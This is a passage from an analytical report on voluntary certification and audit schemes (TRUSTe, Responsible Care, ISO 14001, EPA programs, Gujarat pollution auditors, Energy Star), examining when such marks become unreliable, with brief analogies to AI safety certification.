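He then looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, since a site with neither has fewer ways to fail the tests. The gap narrowed but stayed statistically significant. A site that would otherwise have had a 5% chance of being untrustworthy had about a 7% chance with the seal. Part of the original gap therefore came from the kind of site that joined TRUSTe. The narrower comparison is probably fairer, because a visitor can see whether a site has a form to fill in.

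### Year by year

Edelman also applied the test results to TRUSTe's old member lists. The table shows selected dates and the number of untrustworthy sites on each, calculated from his percentages.

| Date | Sites on TRUSTe's list | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 28 | 0 | 0% |
| January 1999 | 319 | 7 | 2.19% |
| May 1999 | 430 | 7 | 1.63% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 26 | 1.77% |
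| January 2001 | 1,550 | 35 | 2.26% |
| January 2002 | 1,532 | 40 | 2.61% |
| January 2003 | 1,208 | 27 | 2.24% |
| November 2004 | 1,172 | 35 | 2.99% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 53 | 3.41% |

The first row is weak evidence, because even if 3.4% of the companies drawn to TRUSTe had been untrustworthy from the beginning, a group of 28 would have included none of them about 38% of the time.

Membership more than tripled between May 1999 and January 2000, but the share of untrustworthy sites hardly changed. Over the next six years that share nearly doubled, while membership grew by only 87 sites. The number of members was therefore a poor guide to the seal's reliability. The change after 2000 came mostly from turnover, as some companies left and others with worse habits replaced them.

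Growth did matter at the end of the period. From November 2004 to January 2006, the list grew by 382 sites, and the number of untrustworthy sites on it rose by 18. That increase equals 4.7% of the net growth, well above the percentage of untrustworthy sites already on the list.

The yearly shares cover every listed member, including sites too obscure to be among the half million, so they are not comparable with the 5.4% and 2.5% in the main result. The 1.77% for January 2000 shows that TRUSTe's members looked better then than later, but not that they were ever better than the average site.

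Edelman had no tests from 1998 or 2000, so he treated a site's later behaviour as a guide to its earlier behaviour. If dishonest members from 1999 had gone out of business before SiteAdvisor could test them, the early lists would look cleaner than they were, which would exaggerate the rise in dishonest members. The archived lists may also be incomplete. The Los Angeles Times counted 1,900 TRUSTe seals in December 2000, while Edelman's list for January 2001 has 1,550 sites.

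SiteAdvisor also tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. TRUSTe did not limit how much email a member could send, and its website seal did not restrict the software a member offered. A member could send hundreds of messages a week and still comply. Edelman argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, so SiteAdvisor's tests come closer to what they cared about. That is a reasonable defence of using the tests to judge whether the seal helped users, but his figures cannot show how many certificates were false under TRUSTe's own rules.

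The seal's narrow scope widened this gap. In 1999 TRUSTe declined to investigate RealNetworks, a member whose music software secretly collected data on what people listened to, because the software only indirectly involved a website. That year it also took no action when AOL passed member details to telemarketers, because the seal covered aol.com but not members.aol.com. Connolly points out that people who decided to join AOL went from aol.com to members.aol.com.

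Edelman also had a possible conflict of interest, which he disclosed. He sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, a for-profit company that judged websites. The test results are SiteAdvisor's, so an outsider would have to repeat the tests to rule out bias.

### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study in a blog post. It wrote that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. It added that SiteAdvisor tended to err toward calling sites untrustworthy, while an accreditation program like its own would err toward calling them trustworthy.

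TRUSTe refused 12% of applicants, but that rate does not show whether it refused the right ones. The changes it required are harder still to assess because TRUSTe did not describe them, even in general terms. They could have ranged from ending a harmful practice to rewording a privacy policy.

Edelman had named four bad members. They included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known for installing itself without consent, and Maxmoolah, which offered "free" gifts and where signing up led to 485 emails a week. TRUSTe answered that these two had left the program and that a third, FunWebProducts, had never been a member and was listed because of a database error. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least 8, and that some of the mistaken entries had stayed on the public list for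 17 months or more.

Such errors would inflate his result, but probably not by enough to overturn it. TRUSTe eventually claimed more than a dozen such errors, by Connolly's count. If 12 of the 50 untrustworthy sites had never been members, the share of certified sites that were untrustworthy would fall from 5.4% to about 4.2%. It would take 28 such errors to lower it to 2.5%, the rate for uncertified sites.

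TRUSTe's handling of complaints is harder to defend. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its fact sheet for 2006 listed two revocations in ten years. Edelman considers whether revocations were rare because members feared them and complied. He rejects this explanation because TRUSTe had a small staff and relied heavily on members' statements about themselves, while outsiders kept finding the violations.

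One of the two revocations concerned Gratis Internet, which had sold the details of 7.2 million people in breach of its privacy policy. TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and found no problem. It withdrew the seal in February 2005 and later cited the case as proof that its enforcement worked.

### Why a weak seal lasts

The draft of Edelman's study turns his two explanations for the survival of weak marks, slow-learning buyers and naive ones, into simple models.

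In the first, buyers start with a correct belief about the lowest quality that the certifier accepts, and revise it a little each year:

new belief = ρ × old belief + (1 − ρ) × true minimum

Here ρ (rho) is the weight buyers give to their earlier beliefs. They keep trusting the mark as long as they believe quality is at least as high as they demand.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers trust a mark only if they believe its minimum is at least 50. A certifier admits only companies above 80 in its first year, then lowers the bar to 20 permanently. If ρ is 0.9, buyers believe the minimum is 74 in the second year, about 69 in the third and 52 in the seventh. They stop trusting the mark in the eighth year, when their estimate falls to 49. For the six years before that, the certifier sells the mark to 80% of companies. If it had kept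 the bar at 50, it could have sold the mark to 50% of companies every year indefinitely. Lowering the bar pays if the certifier values next year's income at less than about 85% of this year's. If buyers learn more slowly, with ρ at 0.95, it pays below about 93%.

Edelman assumes that the certifier can't tighten its standards once it has loosened them. If it could, it would do so shortly before buyers lost faith, and buyers would still have been misled until then.

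Slow learning explains how a weak mark survives, but not how its holders come to be worse than everyone else. In the model, members are still better than average, because the worst companies cannot join. For the average member to be worse, good companies must stay away, and this is what the second model describes. A company buys the seal only if it earns enough extra from naive visitors, who always trust it, to cover the fee:

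visitors × profit per sale × share of naive visitors × rise in their chance of buying > fee

If a shop has 200,000 visitors a year and one in five is naive, a seal that persuades one more in every hundred of those 40,000 naive visitors to buy adds 400 sales. At a profit of $5 per sale, the shop gains $2,000 a year. TRUSTe's fees in 2000 ranged from $299 to $6,999 depending on company size, so the seal could easily be worth buying. Obscure or dubious sites gain most because customers already trust well-known ones.

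eBay is Edelman's example of a company with little to gain, yet eBay displayed the seal on its registration page. His other explanation may fit such members better, that the large companies behind TRUSTe supported it because it helped them to avoid regulation. TRUSTe's history fits the slow-learning account in outline, with respectable founders first and controversial sites later, but the data do not rule out simpler explanations. The companies that sold intrusive advertising software may just have become more common.

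### BBBOnLine, the stricter rival

The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of American organisations that handle complaints about companies, launched its own privacy seal, BBBOnLine, in 1999. Its top fee was about the same as TRUSTe's, but its requirements were stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local BBB, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. By December 2000, BBBOnLine had awarded about 700 seals and was processing 1,400 applications. Two of its sponsors, Microsoft and AOL, had not yet qualified.

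In Edelman's data, 3 of 287 BBBOnLine members (1.0%) were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of other sites. The difference is not statistically significant, since a random group of 287 ordinary sites would contain three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time. BBBOnLine's members may therefore have been no better than average. They were clearly better than TRUSTe's members, 5.4% of which were untrustworthy. Even with so few sites, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

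Edelman writes that BBBOnLine's good result also holds among sites with forms or downloads. But the coefficient he prints for that comparison is negative, which would mean that its members did worse than similar sites. The coefficient falls just short of statistical significance and may be a misprint. Either way, it does not support a claim that sites with the seal were better.

BBBOnLine's privacy seal never grew much beyond 700 members. It stopped taking applications in 2007, which Edelman attributes to low participation, and closed on 1 July 2008. A third seal, WebTrust, required an accountant to inspect the company every 90 days, and had certified two sites by the end of 2000. The BBB's Reliability seal, which involved less scrutiny, reached about 50,000 members. Edelman found its members somewhat less trustworthy than those of the privacy seal.

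The stricter of these schemes stayed small. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants as well as demanding rules, so these cases don't show whether a strict privacy seal could have grown large with more staff. Strict admission did not guarantee independence either. Connolly cites an analysis from 2000 of a case in which BBBOnLine withdrew a published decision, apparently after eBay threatened to leave.

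### The reviews that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008, the month BBBOnLine closed. In 2014 the FTC brought a case against it, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*. According to the FTC, TRUSTe's published rules required every member to be rechecked each year, but TRUSTe skipped this check more than 1,000 times from 2006 until January 2013.

The yearly check was supposed to catch new uses of personal data, changes of ownership and changes in a member's business model, which are the main ways a sound member might become unsound. *Statement of Chairwoman Ramirez, Commissioner Brill, and Commissioner McSweeny* (2014) called the check "a cornerstone of the service TRUSTe provides". The FTC also charged TRUSTe with renewing the seals of companies whose privacy policies still described it as a non-profit. *Partial Dissent of Commissioner Maureen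 K. Ohlhausen* (2014) objected to that second charge on legal grounds but supported the one about skipped reviews.

TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. SecurityWeek reported that TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said the missing reviews were for customers on multi-year terms and made up 10% of all reviews in the period. Without a review, a member could change its practices with little risk that TRUSTe would notice unless somebody complained.

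The FTC's case cannot explain the rising share of untrustworthy members in Edelman's table, because the table ends in 2006, when the period covered by the allegations begins. The case does show that the public may take years to learn that a scheme has loosened its checks. The FTC announced its charges in November 2014, about eight years after the first skipped reviews.

TRUSTe paid $200,000, about 4% of the $5 million in annual revenue that Connolly reported for 2008. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. It forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process and adds reporting duties for its children's privacy program. The FTC charged TRUSTe with deception, so it probably would have had no such case against a scheme that had never promised yearly reviews. The order set no minimum standard or amount of checking for TRUSTe's general seal.

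## Comparisons of certified firms with similar uncertified ones

Edelman tested each website once, so he could show that TRUSTe's members were worse than other sites but not whether joining had changed their behavior. Environmental schemes allow a better test. Since 1987, many American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, whether or not they belong to a scheme, so researchers can follow the same plants for a decade and compare those whose owners joined with those whose owners didn't.

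A buyer comparing certified and uncertified firms wants to know whether members are better, for whatever reason. A regulator who is thinking of relying on a scheme wants to know whether joining makes a company better than it would otherwise have been. If a scheme attracts only clean firms and changes none of them, its mark is informative to buyers even though the scheme has no effect. A scheme can also improve the firms that join and still have a misleading mark, if it attracts the dirtiest firms and cleans them up only halfway. Most of the studies in this section address the regulator's question, so they try to remove self-selection, meaning the ways in which firms that join already differed from firms that don't. Those differences still matter to buyers, because they are part of why members are better or worse than non-members.

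### Responsible Care without inspectors

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American chemical trade association, adopted a program called Responsible Care in October 1989. The industry's reputation had suffered after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that every member had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices, but the codes set no level of pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

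The program was closer to a pledge than to a certified mark, since no outsider checked members' compliance. It is therefore a useful test of what peer pressure and reputation can do alone. Supporters hoped that chief executives of lagging companies would feel embarrassed in front of their peers, and that their companies would absorb new norms and learn better methods from leading companies. Sceptics expected poor performers to join to deflect criticism.

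King and Lenox used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each sector and year, they then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

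Members in 1990 were larger and better known than other chemical firms. They were also dirtier than firms of similar size in the same sector, and they tended to operate in dirtier sectors. Membership was therefore a poor guide for buyers, much as the TRUSTe seal was. King and Lenox concede that members may only have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

After 1990, members' scores also improved more slowly than those of non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in the yearly change of a firm's score. It kept the same direction but was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, a method that removes lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time. This method can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King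 and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the program did harm, though they are more confident that it did no good.

In King and Lenox's figures for total emissions, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while members cut theirs only about 2 points faster. They suggest that the program may have helped outsiders more than members, perhaps by drawing campaigners' and regulators' attention to companies that had not joined.

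Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that those fixed-effects results rest on too few firms and on poor data about output. For example, a plant whose output fell by a fifth should report a production ratio of 0.8, but might report 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use data on 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001 and measure toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee.

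Gamper-Rabindran and Finger handle self-selection with instrumental variables. An instrument affects whether a firm joins but cannot affect the pollution of the plant under study in any other way. Suppose local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, and all its plants join together, including one in Louisiana, where New Jersey politics has no influence. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes after that, membership is a likely cause. This reasoning assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another. For firms with a single plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to use other instruments, such as whether the firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Those are easier to doubt, because firms that join trade associations may differ from others in ways that also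 affect pollution.

Before this correction, members' plants polluted about 20% more per employee than similar non-members' plants. After it, the gap was 3 to 5% and not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 2% less pollution to 12% more. Much of the original gap therefore came from the kind of firm that joined. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger split the years into blocks, members were 7 to 9% more pollution-intensive in several of them, though this was significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. Pollution intensity was falling by about 6% a year on average, so an increase of that size would cancel more than a year of progress. With a larger sample of 3,278 plants, they later estimated the average increase in pollution at about 16%.

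Estimates of the increase in pollution range from roughly nothing to 16%, so it is unclear how much harm the program did, if any. None suggests that it reduced pollution by a worthwhile amount. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that pollution may have increased because firms treated joining as a substitute for the costlier work of cutting pollution, or because regulators watched members less closely.

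### What changed when inspectors arrived

In the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King reports that the chemical industry responded to this criticism by changing the program's leadership, bringing in outside verification and designing a system for disciplining members that did not comply. He writes that his more recent research seems to show a positive effect, because participants had become more likely to run environmental management systems that were reducing their toxic waste. He also reports that the program raised the share prices of chemical firms by easing public fears.

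This is weaker support for outside checks than it first appears. The research that King cites on toxic waste is a 2005 paper about ISO 14001, so the benefit may come from that certificate rather than from Responsible Care. Responsible Care also made outside certification compulsory for its members only in 2005, the year the paper came out. A calmer public could help share prices even if emissions stayed the same.

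Two later studies tested the new requirement. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared how emissions changed at members' and non-members' plants after certification became compulsory for members, using instrumental variables to account for self-selection. They found no statistically significant effect on average, and this result held under several sets of assumptions.

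Accidents may be a better test of the program than emissions, since the industry founded it after one. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, asked whether certification made accidents rarer or less severe. They studied 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms over the same years and again found no statistically significant average effect. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. But the lack of a significant effect on either emissions or accidents makes it hard to argue that adding inspectors made Responsible Care effective.

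The comparison could miss some benefit because the old rules ended in 2002, and companies that prepared early for the 2005 deadline would have improved before the period that counts as "after". Also, if a program's codes require procedures but set no emission limits, an auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction plan even if the company isn't emitting any less.

### ISO 14001 and the law

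The most favourable evidence for a voluntary certificate comes from ISO 14001. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air rules, of which 151 held the certificate at the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 when the authorities listed each facility as out of compliance with the law.

Plants with middling legal records were the most likely to seek the certificate, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified plants would mislead. Potoski and Prakash therefore first modelled which plants joined, using past compliance, inspections, size, emissions, state policy and the education of nearby residents. They then estimated the effect of joining on later compliance, adjusting for unmeasured factors that might influence both.

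They estimate that certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by a little over 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year. This is a large effect, since the average facility was out of compliance 11.4% of the time. The paper also gives averages of 11.4% for certified facilities and 12.5% for the rest, a gap of only about four days a year. Those two figures cannot be simple averages, because uncertified facilities made up 96% of the sample and a 12.5% rate among them would have brought the overall figure to at least 12%. The case for a large effect therefore depends more on the statistical model than on any visible difference between the two groups.

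The model's instrument, the amount a plant emitted in 1995 and 1996, is a weak point. Potoski and Prakash assume that emissions affect legal compliance only by making a plant more likely to join. They defend this by noting that clean-air law mostly prescribes equipment, record-keeping and reporting rather than a level of emissions. But a plant that emits more may have more equipment to maintain and more rules it could break. They report similar results without the instrument and with several other methods, which makes this less of a concern. They also acknowledge that some certified plants may have belonged to other voluntary programs that account for part of the effect.

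The evidence that ISO 14001 reduces pollution itself is weaker. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, found that among American makers of transport equipment, certification reduced on-site toxic releases only at the 10% of sites that released the most, and did not reduce off-site releases. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention that certified pulp and paper mills in Quebec did worse than comparable uncertified mills, just as members of Responsible Care did worse than comparable non-members.

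Voluntary schemes seem to do the most good for poor performers. Nemati and colleagues found an effect only at the dirtiest sites. Potoski and Prakash found a somewhat smaller effect among facilities that started with perfect legal records. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that Responsible Care's results were least bad at plants that had been polluting heavily. If this pattern holds, a scheme owner who wants to reduce harm has a reason to admit poor performers, even though each one admitted makes the mark less reliable for a buyer. Potoski and Prakash note that American government programs tend to restrict entry to good performers, while ISO 14001 accepts any facility that will set up and maintain the required system.

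### How much credit outside audits deserve

Certified ISO 14001 facilities had outside auditors and did better, while early Responsible Care members had none and did not. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that the audits helped, and the regulators and plant managers they interviewed repeatedly described the audit as a safeguard against companies that would otherwise shirk. Their data could not test this, because they compared certified facilities with facilities that had no certificate. ISO also lets a company follow the standard and declare its own compliance. Comparing those companies with certified ones would come much closer to isolating the audit's effect.

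The two schemes differed in more than their audits. ISO 14001 had a strong reputation among regulators, and setting up and auditing a system cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, which probably deterred some companies that had no intention of following through. The researchers also measured different outcomes. A facility could be out of compliance because it had broken a procedural condition of its permit, sometimes through ignorance of the rules. A management system that assigns someone to track legal duties, and an auditor who checks the records every year, could plausibly prevent many of these breaches. Cutting emissions may require new equipment, which neither the system nor the auditor supplies.

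Outside audits could explain better record-keeping, fewer missed legal duties and fewer members who adopt a standard only on paper, but not improvements that the standard doesn't require. To keep an ISO 14001 certificate, a company must commit to legal compliance but need not show that its compliance has improved, and Potoski and Prakash found no apparent mechanism for punishing members that fell short. The same limit applies to AI companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

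### Better rewards, fewer members

The comparisons so far are between members of a single scheme and other firms. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash (2008) instead compare whole schemes, all of them voluntary programs run by the EPA. Unlike a private scheme owner, the EPA can offer relief from regulation. They found that the programs with the largest rewards tended to have the fewest members. The table compares two of those programs with ISO 14001.

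| Scheme | What a member had to do | What it got | American members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 (1991–1995) | Send a short letter promising to cut any amount of at least one of 17 chemicals | A certificate of appreciation | About 1,300 |
| Performance Track (from 2000) | Pass an outside assessment of its management system, show a clean legal record, complete a 29-page application and report publicly every year | A logo, fewer routine inspections and lighter reporting duties | 533 in April 2008 |
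| ISO 14001 | Run a management system that passes an outside audit | A certificate and perhaps some goodwill from regulators | Nearly 5,600 |

The EPA's 33/50 program aimed to cut national releases of its target chemicals by 33% and then 50%, and releases fell by 55% between 1988 and 1995. But 28% of that fall happened before the program began, and about a fifth of the reductions came from a single chemical that an international treaty was already phasing out. The EPA never checked whether companies kept their promises, and it gave certificates to up to 40% of participants without being able to work out what reduction, if any, they had promised. Participants cut their releases by 49% from 1991 to 1994, compared with 30% for non-participants, but researchers who controlled for other influences disagree about whether the program caused the difference.

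Performance Track was much stricter, and the EPA visited about 10% of its members each year. Coglianese and Nash attribute its small size to politics. When a government agency offers companies relief from the law, environmental groups and legislators demand proof that the companies deserve it, so the agency adds entry requirements faster than it can add rewards. The EPA estimated that two of its exemptions were worth about $1,350 a year to the average member, which would persuade few managers to fill in a 29-page application. Despite the strict entry requirements, the EPA's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reported in 2007 that some members did worse than their sector's average on legal compliance and toxic releases.

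Coglianese and Nash conclude that government programs can have high growth or high standards but not both. Their comparison with ISO 14001 suggests that this trade-off is harsher for some schemes than others. They describe ISO 14001's requirements as somewhat similar to Performance Track's and its official rewards as smaller, yet it had about ten times as many American members. Pressure from customers is a likely reason. Ford required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001, and a supplier that might lose Ford's business has far more at stake than the $1,350 a factory might lose. Potoski and Prakash also found that virtually all the large car makers in the United States were moving towards certifying their own plants.

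Members will accept a stricter standard as long as leaving would be worse for them, so a scheme whose mark large customers insist on has room to tighten its rules without losing members. A scheme whose members gain little would lose them if it asked for much more. Coglianese and Nash's evidence can't show how much room there is, because it covers only a few programs, and they differ in age, audience and purpose as well as in rewards.

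### Averages and growth

Comparing members with similar non-members gives one average difference for all the members a scheme had during the study. That average can be quite informative about a scheme like Responsible Care, where several teams using different methods failed to find a benefit. But it is of little use for judging what happens as a scheme grows, because that requires comparing members who joined late with those who joined early.

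Responsible Care offers limited evidence on whether growth dilutes a certification. In King and Lenox's data, its membership rose from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They found little difference between new and existing members, and no sign that dirty companies were rushing in or clean ones leaving. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's estimates show no steady trend either: members were 9%, 5%, 2% and 9% more pollution-intensive in successive three-year periods. There was no obvious dilution, but the program grew by only 30 firms, and its early members were dirtier than average, so membership was not a sign of cleaner performance to begin with.

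ISO 14001 grew far more, from 1,645 certified facilities in the United States in 2001 to more than three times as many by 2008. Potoski and Prakash's result covers 151 plants that joined in the first five years, when a certificate was still unusual, so it doesn't show that the thousands of plants that joined later were equally serious. To find out, researchers would have to group plants by the year they joined and apply the same test to each group, as Edelman did with TRUSTe's yearly lists.

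Even that would miss any effect of growth on existing members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger calculated what would have happened if the 884 plants outside Responsible Care in 1999 had joined and behaved as members did. Pollution intensity would have risen significantly at 377 of them and fallen at 17. They add that the calculation leaves out how existing members would react. As in the club model, many newcomers could leave older members with less reason to make an effort, and a study that assumes each firm behaves independently of the others will not detect this.

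As more companies join a scheme, the uncertified firms left for comparison become fewer and less typical. Those firms may also improve because of the scheme, as King and Lenox suspected. Researchers studying Responsible Care could compare its members with well over a thousand chemical firms outside it. If eight of ten frontier AI developers held a safety mark, only two would be left for comparison, and each would probably have an unusual reason for staying out.

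## Experiments on how auditors report and how buyers read marks

Comparisons like those of Responsible Care and ISO 14001 depend on assumptions about why some firms joined and others didn't. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which companies get a different auditor or which shoppers see a badge. Most are short and test only one step between the company and the buyer, such as whether auditors report what they find or whether a badge changes what buyers do, so they can't show a mark losing its meaning over ten years.

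### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the court limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off a firm that filed false reports.

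The safeguards did not work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping samples.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new arrangement, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days later, to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings.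 In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured a sample of plants under the old arrangement, and the auditors of those plants did not expect it. The table compares the auditors' readings with the engineers', using figures calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

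| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Excess reported by the auditors | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old arrangement, at least 65% of the readings that were actually over the limit were reported as passes, compared with at least 14% under the new one. In the terms of Bayes' rule, P(mark | unsound) fell by more than three-quarters while the standard stayed the same. The new arrangement made false passes about 80% less likely, which means they had been about five times as common before. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a Harvard Business School summary for managers, wrongly says that audits were 80% more likely to give a falsely rosy picture when the factory chose the auditor.

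The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, which for soot and other fine particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of gas. Auditors under the old arrangement placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7% above it. The engineers found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to measure an excellent result. So the reports concealed the best plants as well as the worst. This is a second harm of lax certification, because a careful company gains nothing from being careful if the auditor writes the same number for everyone.

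The results don't seem to come simply from the new arrangement attracting better auditors. Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at once (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second), and the share of readings that the same firm reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new one. Subtracting the engineers' readings as well gives a result in the same direction, but it is too imprecise to be statistically significant. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution, and reported it more honestly when doing so no longer lost them business.

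### Less pollution, but few new passes

About six months after the last audit, the researchers surveyed pollution at 408 of the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new arrangement. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. Part of the average difference comes from a few plants under the old arrangement with extremely high readings. Capping these readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to believe the readings were genuine.

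The dirtiest plants improved most. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so a plant slightly over it risked less from an honest report. A pass-or-fail mark based on the same limit would have missed nearly all of the benefit, because plants cut their pollution without getting under the limit.

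The researchers introduced the changes to the auditors' contracts as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution at the plants under the new arrangement jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Duflo and colleagues treat this as only suggestive evidence that the pay change mattered, since something else could have changed at the same time. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would profit from a reputation for leniency even if engineers occasionally re-checked its work. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but left fees at the market price, the auditors could not have afforded to do the measurements.

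The flat fee is close to the change Bolton and colleagues recommend for rating agencies, and the re-checks provide the oversight they also call for.

The audits were compulsory, however, and an honest report had consequences. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants at least once. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries. A voluntary scheme is also weaker because a member that dislikes its new auditor can leave.

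### Twenty invented products

Unlike auditors in Gujarat, the officials who ran Energy Star, the American energy-efficiency label, did not depend on applicants for their income. Congress gave the program about $55 million to $61 million a year from 2007 to 2011. If conflicts of interest over fees were the only cause of lax checking, Energy Star's checks should have been strict.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the Energy Star programme by posing as applicants. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators invented four manufacturers and gave them websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks, and nobody called them or visited their addresses. The investigators then applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected 2 and had not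 decided on the other 3 when the investigation ended.

Energy Star approved a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. The application went through an automated system, and officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description, because the energy figures looked plausible. Energy Star also approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes, and an air cleaner whose photograph showed a feather duster and fly strips stuck to a space heater. An official questioned a claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any rival on the list, but accepted an email confirming the number.

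Energy Star did not require an independent check for 16 of the 20 products. It approved 14 of those and rejected none. It required a check for the other four and rejected two of them, a ventilating fan and a light bulb. For the fan, officials contacted the testing body named in the application and learned that it had never tested the product. The third product, an air cleaner, was also supposed to meet an Underwriters Laboratories safety standard. The investigators left the file number blank and said by email that the product complied, and officials approved it without asking Underwriters Laboratories. The fourth, a string of decorative lights with results from an invented laboratory, got no answer.

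GAO gave its invented products figures that met the criteria, chose the product types deliberately and tested only the application process, so its 15 approvals do not show what share of the real products with the label were fakes. Officials pointed out that they also tested products on sale and that manufacturers reported one another, and competitors had complained about the test methods behind LG's refrigerator ratings. But the EPA tested no models between 1992 and 2001 and only 244 between 2002 and 2009, when more than 40,000 qualified. The application forms warned that false statements to the government are a crime, but cited the wrong part of the United States Code.

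### What Energy Star changed

GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) describes the reforms, some of which the EPA and the Department of Energy had agreed on before the undercover results came out. Since January 2011, an EPA-recognised laboratory has had to test each new product, and a separate certifier has had to confirm that it meets the criteria. Accreditors check both the laboratories and the certifiers. Certifiers must also re-test products after they go on sale, taking them from shops or warehouses where possible, and may not let the manufacturer pick the sample. They must report any failure to the EPA within two days. Energy Star set the minimum for re-testing at 10% of certified basic models. The EPA may nominate up to half of the products to be tested, and certifiers choose the rest at random, according to Energy Star's published duties for certifiers.

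Manufacturers pay for this testing, and by August 2011 they could choose among more than 350 recognised laboratories and certifiers. The programme thus went from no checking to something like the arrangement that had failed in Gujarat, where companies picked and paid their own auditors. The reform also added several protections that Gujarat lacked, including random samples from shops and separate tests that the Department of Energy pays for. These changes may be enough, but GAO's follow-up could not show whether they are, because it relied on documents and interviews rather than new undercover applications.

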